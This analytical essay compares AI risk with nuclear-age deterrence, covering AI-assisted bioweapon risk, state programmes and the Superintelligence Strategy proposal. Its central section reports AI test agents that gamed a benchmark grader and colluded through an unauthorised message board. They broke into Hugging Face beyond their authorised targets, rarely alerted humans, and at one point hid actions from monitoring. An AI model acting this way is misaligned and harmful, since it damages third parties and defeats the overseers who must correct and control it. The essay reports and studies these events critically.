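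The attack persuaded several prominent Americans that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those predictions after about 25 years in which no such attack had happened. Anyone who now predicts an AI-assisted pandemic should probably explain why their forecast is better than the earlier ones.

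Aum is only one case, though, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that there are few cases to learn from. Neither agent in these attacks spreads from person to person, so the cult's record shows how hard the work is, but not how much harm a successful attack with a contagious agent would do. Bleek also found that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Better advice might help a group that keeps trying.

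Doubters can also point out that nobody has published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the claim that these models could guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon is unproven. Experts cited by Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* think the work still requires professional skill and equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. RAND's lead author told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

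### Better models and missing safeguards

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, argue that people overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. They separate routine laboratory skills, which beginners learn in days to months, from expert judgement, which takes years, and say the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. Hong's trial partly supports them, since more than half the novices without AI mastered a task that the organisers had expected to be difficult. But very few completed the whole core sequence in the eight weeks.

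We should also discount earlier warnings somewhat. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that the models of the time could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Novices who used similar models a few months later did not do noticeably better than those who used the internet. That doesn't refute a claim about motivated people with some training, but we should ask for more evidence than a model's good answers to questions.

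The argument that models will improve is more convincing. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and developers have released several generations since. Even if no present model is good enough, later ones may be, because the barrier is partly missing knowledge and bad advice, which AI developers are best at fixing.

Safeguards help less once a capable model is open-weight, because users can remove them. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough, because such models can also run on local hardware. Open-weight models usually lag closed ones by four to eight months. The lag could be longer in biology, as it seems to be in the hardest kinds of hacking, but there is too little public testing to tell.

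A downloaded model still can't supply living material or laboratory equipment. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers, and an autumn 2026 digest by Homeland Security News Wire points to new American rules on such orders. Such checks are biology's closest equivalent to the controls on uranium and plutonium, but they are much weaker because thousands of ordinary laboratories need the same supplies. ScholarPeer notes that several of RAND's nine proposed defences would be weaker if the United States adopted them alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build.

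### State programmes

A superpower, the Soviet Union, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, then secretly expanded its work through an organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and, according to defectors, prepared smallpox, which spreads between people, as well as agents that don't.

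The Soviet military wanted large quantities of many biological agents, ready to load into weapons, much as it wanted large numbers of warheads. A group that cared only about starting a pandemic would need none of that, so the size of the Soviet program doesn't show that a biological catastrophe takes tens of thousands of people.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union never used biological weapons in a military operation. This was partly because of disgust and international law, and partly because a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. That risk deters a government more than it deters a cult that expects the world to end, because a government has a population and an economy to lose. It resembles nuclear deterrence, except that the disease itself could harm the attacker's country, even if nobody can identify the attacker.

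The American government believes that some of these programmes continue. The State Department (2025) assesses that Russia has an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and the biological section of its yearly arms control report also covers China, North Korea and Iran. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's finding that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and reports that the country has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) reports that China's military used AI in research on pathogens and toxins with possible military uses. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the intelligence behind it is secret.

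If the assessments are right, Russia and North Korea both have biological weapons programmes, though both are far behind in AI. North Korea's programme is presumably much smaller than Russia's, but for a contagious agent that difference would matter far less than the difference between North Korea's 60 nuclear warheads and Russia's more than 5,000.

### Existing programmes or new groups

AI could increase the danger from a state or from a group that never had a programme, but in different ways. The danger from any attacker depends on the chance that it tries, the chance that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. If a state laboratory already has a 90% chance of producing a known agent, AI could raise that chance by at most a ninth. A group with a 1% chance could become ten times as likely to succeed and still fail nine times out of ten. AI could therefore increase the success rate of newcomers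 far more, and they are also the hardest to deter.

For states, AI is more likely to increase the harm. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian, as quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, that AI used this way amplifies existing expertise. The experts in that article consider organisations with good laboratories the more immediate risk. AI could also weaken the restraint on governments, because a state that could quickly develop a vaccine for its own people would have less to fear from a disease it released. It would still have to vaccinate millions of people without raising suspicion.

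RAND's analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme can mostly get around such obstacles and has to be deterred. An article in Time criticises AI companies for concentrating on the lone attacker with a virus and neglecting states and terrorist groups. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows which kind of attacker will exploit AI first.

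On present evidence, AI probably adds most to the danger from well-funded groups that have some trained biologists and want to kill indiscriminately, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The laboratory trial gives little reason to think that mid-2025 models made lone novices dangerous, and states such as Russia need the help least. Groups like Aum Shinrikyo are very rare, which is the main reason to think the danger is still small. But a single group could cause a catastrophe, and it could work in any country with ordinary laboratories.

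State programmes would remain dangerous even if their governments never intended to use a contagious weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers outside the United States had tried to use Claude for risky work on viruses or toxins, including experiments that might help a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and the researchers may have had no hostile purpose. If AI makes such work quicker and cheaper, more laboratories will do it and more will have accidents, which threats of retaliation cannot deter.

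## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: an attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The attack resembled a laboratory accident, which threats of retaliation cannot deter. The nuclear-age conclusion assumes that a catastrophe requires a choice by someone who holds the weapons, and the attack is a good test of whether that is also true of AI.

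### The test and the message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before deciding how to protect the public version, so it had left off many of the safeguards that customers' models have.

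OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, which would be at least 269, are impossible to solve using the intended flaw. If both figures are right, OpenAI's models had already found the flags for some of these impossible tasks by other means. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six unpaid days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts.

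Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

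The agents organised themselves. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tests but give the rest useful information. OpenAI believes this cooperation came from training in which agents learned to work together on shared tasks.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines and copied some private data. Early on July 12 many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

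### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without solving the task. But they had also read the benchmark's research paper and concluded that the grader would inspect the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

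OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and received full marks, so the advantage they sought by attacking another company didn't exist.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 of the agents mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding a solution or the records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Targeting the grader and searching for solutions are both forms of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend.

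Words such as "motive" describe the reasoning that the models wrote out before they acted, and leave open whether the models wanted anything in the human sense. The counts are rough. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing.

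The transcripts leave little doubt that many agents knew the attack was not allowed. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person. These misgivings rarely had much effect. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to.

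### Twelve days to find the source

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
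| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them. The staff who handled the July 5 investigation did not realize that agents had been communicating. They cleared the old message board by accident when they rebuilt the service it was on. OpenAI identified its own agents twelve days after the new board appeared and nine days after they first ran code at Hugging Face. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's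 own research clusters.

OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face could not tell who the attacker was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company guessed that the attack came from either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because the evidence was full of hacking commands, so the company's staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

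Deterrence depends on knowing whom to threaten. For at least five days after the attack ended, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have identified the attacker. If the target had been a government network, officials might well have suspected a hostile state.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for ordinary failures. In November 2026, several large American organisations suffered computer failures. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. The known causes included a router installation and a software bug.

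### Incidents at other developers

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, said every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. OpenAI benefits from saying so, but Anthropic, its main American competitor, has had similar trouble. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

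Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over what Mark Zuckerberg described as safety and security concerns, though a delay is much weaker evidence than a disclosed break-in.

Britain's AI Security Institute studied this behaviour by giving GPT-6 Astra a hacking task in a fully simulated environment before the model's release, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond the task and attacked unauthorised targets through their software suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older and weaker model, did so in 6.3%. Two models in one simulation can't establish a trend, but we would expect this result if greater capability gives a model more ways to overstep its instructions.

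According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the attack on Hugging Face remains the worst attack by its own models that the company has found. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The pauses and a shelved model

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

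The new precautions soon failed. On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to reach a chatbot outside OpenAI. The company's monitoring detected this within minutes, but California's attorney general alleges that the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

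The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

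Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or a fifth of a four-month lead over open-weight models. OpenAI could give up that much time, but a developer with a lead of a few weeks might feel that it couldn't.

### Capability, training and access

A misaligned system's danger depends on what it can do, how its developer trained it and what it can reach, and very little on its owner's feelings towards the victim. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack, which embarrassed the company, delayed its research and led to a lawsuit.

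Training seems to explain much of the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complicated forms of cheating became more common as the run went on, and that the training had rewarded them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigators to ask whether a developer can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs. The outside investigation of the July attack didn't cover that question, so the answer depends on OpenAI's own account.

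A model's behavior also depends on the conditions in which it runs. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's purpose was no more hostile in one setting than in the other.

The attack also didn't require OpenAI to have an arsenal of hacking tools. The agents found login credentials on the open internet and flaws in other people's software, so nobody could have foreseen the attack from an inventory of OpenAI's own tools. The company's computing power mattered, though, because without it a few stuck agents could not have divided the work among hundreds of others.

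A misaligned model can be dangerous even when its owner is not hostile, though a hostile owner can increase the risk. A model that a government had trained to attack foreign networks, for example, would be more dangerous if it slipped out of control.

### The false alarm of 1983

Nuclear history also has accidents without malice. On the night of September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and that the new system might be at fault. Ground radar showed no missiles. He reported a false alarm, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

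Neither government wanted a war that night, so the danger, like the one in July 2026, did not require hostile intent. But the false alarm was dangerous only because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and could launch them at short notice. The same faulty satellite would have harmed nobody if it had belonged to a state without missiles. Even if Petrov had believed the warning, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

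At OpenAI, no human made a decision between the malfunction and the attack. The company chose to run the test, and hundreds of agents then made thousands of small choices that together produced a break-in. Nobody had the chance Petrov had to judge an alarm, because the monitoring that might have raised one was off.

The assumption about decision therefore fails for misalignment. Nobody can deter an attack that the attacker's owner doesn't know about, but the threat of fines and lawsuits may still make the owner more careful beforehand. This is closer to how governments regulate chemical plants than to how they deter missile attacks.

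### Why well-meaning developers take too much risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues use two models to describe how competition and honest mistakes can undermine the obvious remedy for carelessness, which is for developers to take more care.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where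 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, the point at which none can gain by changing its choice alone is *s* = *μ* / (*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Some examples:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
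| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger. A high *μ* reduces it, because when teams differ widely in skill, skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins. No team wants a disaster, but each takes the risk because its rivals may win if it doesn't.

The most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capability. If two teams with *e* and *μ* both at 1 have this information, the weaker one gives up safety entirely, since it has nothing to lose. The stronger one can keep only as much safety as its lead, so it takes more risk when its rival is close. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

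The model is too simple in some ways. It has one winner and one possible disaster, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a routine test, long before there was a winner. It also assumes that safety always slows development, but better monitoring might have saved OpenAI several weeks of delay. The two pauses show that a leading company can slow down when it is alarmed enough. Even so, the model explains how rivalry between Washington and Beijing could raise the risk of an accident although neither government wants one.

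*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, is about honest mistakes in a group of people who all want to do good and can each take some action alone. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish the discovery. Each person estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The person with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for everyone.

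Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. With five people who judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If the five shared their estimates and acted only on the average, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1%.

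Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is the clearest case in AI of a decision that one developer can make alone and nobody can undo. Restarting a risky test is similar. In July OpenAI approved the restart on its own judgement, although it didn't yet understand why its systems had failed, and Hugging Face had no say.

Developers judge somewhat less independently than the example assumes. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. This lowers the 58%, but averaging their opinions doesn't help if they all make the same error.

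Sharing information makes the race more dangerous and the curse less so because the two models involve different kinds of information. Developers in a race become more reckless when they learn how close their rivals are, but developers facing the curse become more careful when they learn what others know about a danger. A good agreement between companies would therefore cover incidents and safety test results, but not their progress on their next models.

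### Small harm, faulty tests and human error

The damage in July was slight. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking benchmarks, and had not tampered with any public models. An employee who worked on its investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the idea that the agent went rogue, saying it was given a task and cheated.

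Woodward is right that the agents weren't rebelling, but their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and they knew it. An AI system can be misaligned without hating anyone. The harm stayed small partly because the agents needed very little from Hugging Face. With administrator-level access, they could have deleted or altered a great deal if they had thought it would help their scores. At least one agent decided for ethical reasons not to shut down machines, which is encouraging, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

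Five datasets are still very far from a global catastrophe. A United Nations scientific panel, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for almost two weeks, but once it noticed them it began shutting the tests down, and by its own account it contained the incident. A catastrophe would probably require agents that could survive an attempt to shut them down, or do irreversible damage before anyone tried.

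Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His forecast isn't neutral, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and he was arguing for slower development. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one we get. We have no good way to estimate the probability of either claim. The incident does show that several ingredients of such a takeover exist, including cooperation between agents that their developer had tried to keep apart.

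The objection that the tests were misconfigured applies better to the Anthropic cases. A model that attacks a real company because testers accidentally connected it to the internet may have treated the company as part of the exercise. In that case, the attack is more evidence of the testers' mistake than of the model's aims. The objection fails for the July attack, because many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task. For the victims, though, it makes little difference whether the cause was the test setup or the model's aims.

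California makes the strongest case for human error. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

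No court has ruled on these allegations, and at least one appears to conflict with OpenAI's published account. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but OpenAI wrote in August that its own alert led it to the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face.

Even if Bonta is right about everything else, nobody ordered the attack. Human error and misalignment can both contribute to the same attack. Better management would reduce the risk, as the hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later tests suggests. But a company that grows quickly under competitive pressure will make mistakes, and *Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to expect more of them when the race is close.

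### Leading developers now, followers later

At present this risk lies mainly with a few frontier developers in the leading states, and nearly all the known cases are American. These companies have the most capable models and enough computing power to run tens of thousands of agents at once. They also run experimental models with fewer safeguards than anything they sell, so the danger can be greatest while a model still has no customers, as was the case with OpenAI's research model.

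Chinese developers presumably face the same problem, but we know much less about their internal tests, and they may have had incidents that nobody reported. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents by the time California sued, although it had reportedly told investigators about more than 80.

This supports the nuclear-age conclusion in one respect, since most of the risk comes from the leaders, but the reason is different. The United States and the Soviet Union were dangerous because they had built huge arsenals to use against each other if necessary. The United States is a source of this risk because OpenAI and Anthropic happen to be based there, and it would remain one even if its government had no enemies.

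OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the attack. If open models trail by the usual four to eight months, they would reach that level between November 2026 and March 2027, or later if they lag further in the hardest kinds of hacking. A state behind the frontier could then have a similar accident. It would be running fewer agents, but it might also have no monitoring or outside investigators and be unwilling to admit what had happened.

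Even then, the leading states would share responsibility for the accident. Russia and Iran have adapted foreign models, and an adapted model may keep tendencies that its original developer trained into it. If a Chinese company had accidentally rewarded its model for cheating, an Iranian agency could download the model with that tendency and run it on a network unknown to the developer.

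## Superintelligence Strategy: a policy built on the nuclear division

During the Cold War, the superpowers deterred each other and worked together to keep nuclear weapons from almost everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose much the same arrangement for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before taking charge of Meta's AI models.

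*Superintelligence Strategy* is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes that the leading states deter each other from trying to dominate the world with it, and that they jointly deny dangerous models to "rogue actors", its term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. It also recommends that states make their own AI chips and drones, partly because so much chip production is in Taiwan.

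Superintelligence Strategy takes from the nuclear age the idea that leaders and followers need different treatment. It argues that threats should restrain the leaders, who have a great deal to lose, while rogue actors, who are less predictable, should never get the means to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't claim that only the leaders are dangerous, and it warns that a small release of a pathogen could grow into a worldwide disaster.

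### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that built superintelligence first would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of it. Losing control would put everyone at risk, while a state that kept control might find every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly.

The quickest route would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research for the next generation of AI without people. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

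Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. In their example of an escalation ladder, rivals first spy on a developer's messages and staff. They then turn to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities.

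Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the default situation, which needs no treaty, because data centres are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, and Superintelligence Strategy proposes a similar understanding about fortifying data centres. It also recommends building them far from cities.

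*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a government crash programme to get superintelligence first, because China would detect it and attack it. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended such a programme in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Unlike its nuclear model, MAIM threatens to wreck a project before anyone has used it. This is closer to Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor in 1981 than to anything the superpowers did to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

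Governments that have attacked nuclear programmes chose weaker opponents without the bomb, and even those attacks have not always worked. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have not succeeded so far. China and the United States are far more dangerous to attack than Iran.

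### Controls on chips, weights and users

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control to deal with rogue actors. The first would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip could also calculate its location from signal delays and shut down if it entered a prohibited country.

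Another set of controls would protect model weights from theft. The last would require AI companies to screen for malicious use, much as suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens.

The case for controlling chips rests on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But a rogue actor can skip training by downloading a finished model. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes about 24 H100 chips. If the world's AI computing power equals 17.1 million H100s, a system that tracked 99.99% of it would still miss the equivalent of about 1,700 chips, enough to run some 70 copies. Such a system could prevent someone from secretly building a data centre with 100,000 chips, but probably not from secretly running one copy on three servers.

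Each part of the strategy therefore needs different assumptions from the nuclear case.

| Part of the strategy | Assumptions it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence between leading states | Scale, state custody, decision | Companies run the projects, and accidents happen without a decision |
| Control of chips | Scarcity, scale | Some attacks need very few chips |
| Protection of weights | Scarcity, custody by states or companies | Several developers publish their weights |
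| Screening of users | Custody by companies | Users can remove safeguards from downloaded models |

Deterrence needs scale because rivals can only find and damage a bid for dominance if it takes a large project. It needs decision because a threat must reach somebody who can call the project off. It also needs state custody, the least obvious requirement, because if Beijing demanded that an American company stop a training run, the White House would have to be able to stop it. In June 2026 the White House showed that it could halt the release of a finished model within hours, but OpenAI itself decided to pause training later that year.

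### Seeing a bid for dominance

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute questions whether a government would know that a rival was close to superintelligence. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the American nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would leave no such particles, and people might recognise it only gradually. China's DeepSeek had already surprised Americans with a cheap, capable model, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised them in 1957.

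This uncertainty is dangerous because a government could have reason to attack a project that is probably not a bid for dominance. Suppose it expects harm *L* if a rival achieves dominance, and harm *c* from retaliation if it sabotages the rival's project. If sabotage always works, attacking is worthwhile once the probability that the project is a real bid for dominance exceeds *c* / *L*. A government that considers a rival's dominance 20 times as bad as the retaliation would attack at a probability of just over 5%. If it judged the probability correctly, about 19 out of 20 such attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat.

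Hendrycks and colleagues reply that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to let rivals inspect their data centres. AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model, without revealing its secrets.

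These methods would help a government find out what a developer is doing, but the government would still have to decide when that becomes intolerable. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, but nobody has said what share should lead a rival to attack. Spies also can't learn from a company's messages what its staff don't know, and OpenAI took twelve days to find out what its own agents were doing in July.

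The Modern War Institute essay adds that uncertainty can also restrain governments, because a leader who is unsure of the balance may hesitate to strike first. That would make war less likely but would also weaken the threat MAIM depends on.

AI also lacks a moment like Hiroshima, when the world saw what the new weapon could do. The essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. If AI is similar, a government would have more time than MAIM implies to respond to a rival's breakthrough without an attack. But a sudden gain in hacking or weapons research wouldn't have to spread through the economy to be dangerous.

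### Sabotage and the path to war

Covert sabotage is feasible. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged machines at an Iranian enrichment plant, and training runs are so unpredictable that a developer could mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. But an attack that the victim takes for a fault doesn't deter anyone, because deterrence requires the other side to know that the attacker can do it again. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by asking states to make their readiness to sabotage widely known.

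Sabotage also might not stop a project for long. Developers can keep copies of their weights and code, so a spoiled training run may delay them by weeks or months. Destroying a data centre would delay them longer, but the attacker would have to bomb a nuclear-armed state.

Some kinds of sabotage could cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning a rival's training data or corrupting its model's weights. The Modern War Institute essay warns that tampering with a superintelligent system might damage whatever keeps the system's aims compatible with its owner's. It suggests that nuclear powers may eventually declare some kinds of tampering off limits, at least for systems connected with nuclear weapons.

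A bigger danger is that governments will misread each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that AI-assisted attacks are hard to trace and could set off a conflict between great powers. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing might well have mistaken the accident for the start of an American sabotage campaign. It could then have retaliated for an attack that Washington knew nothing about.

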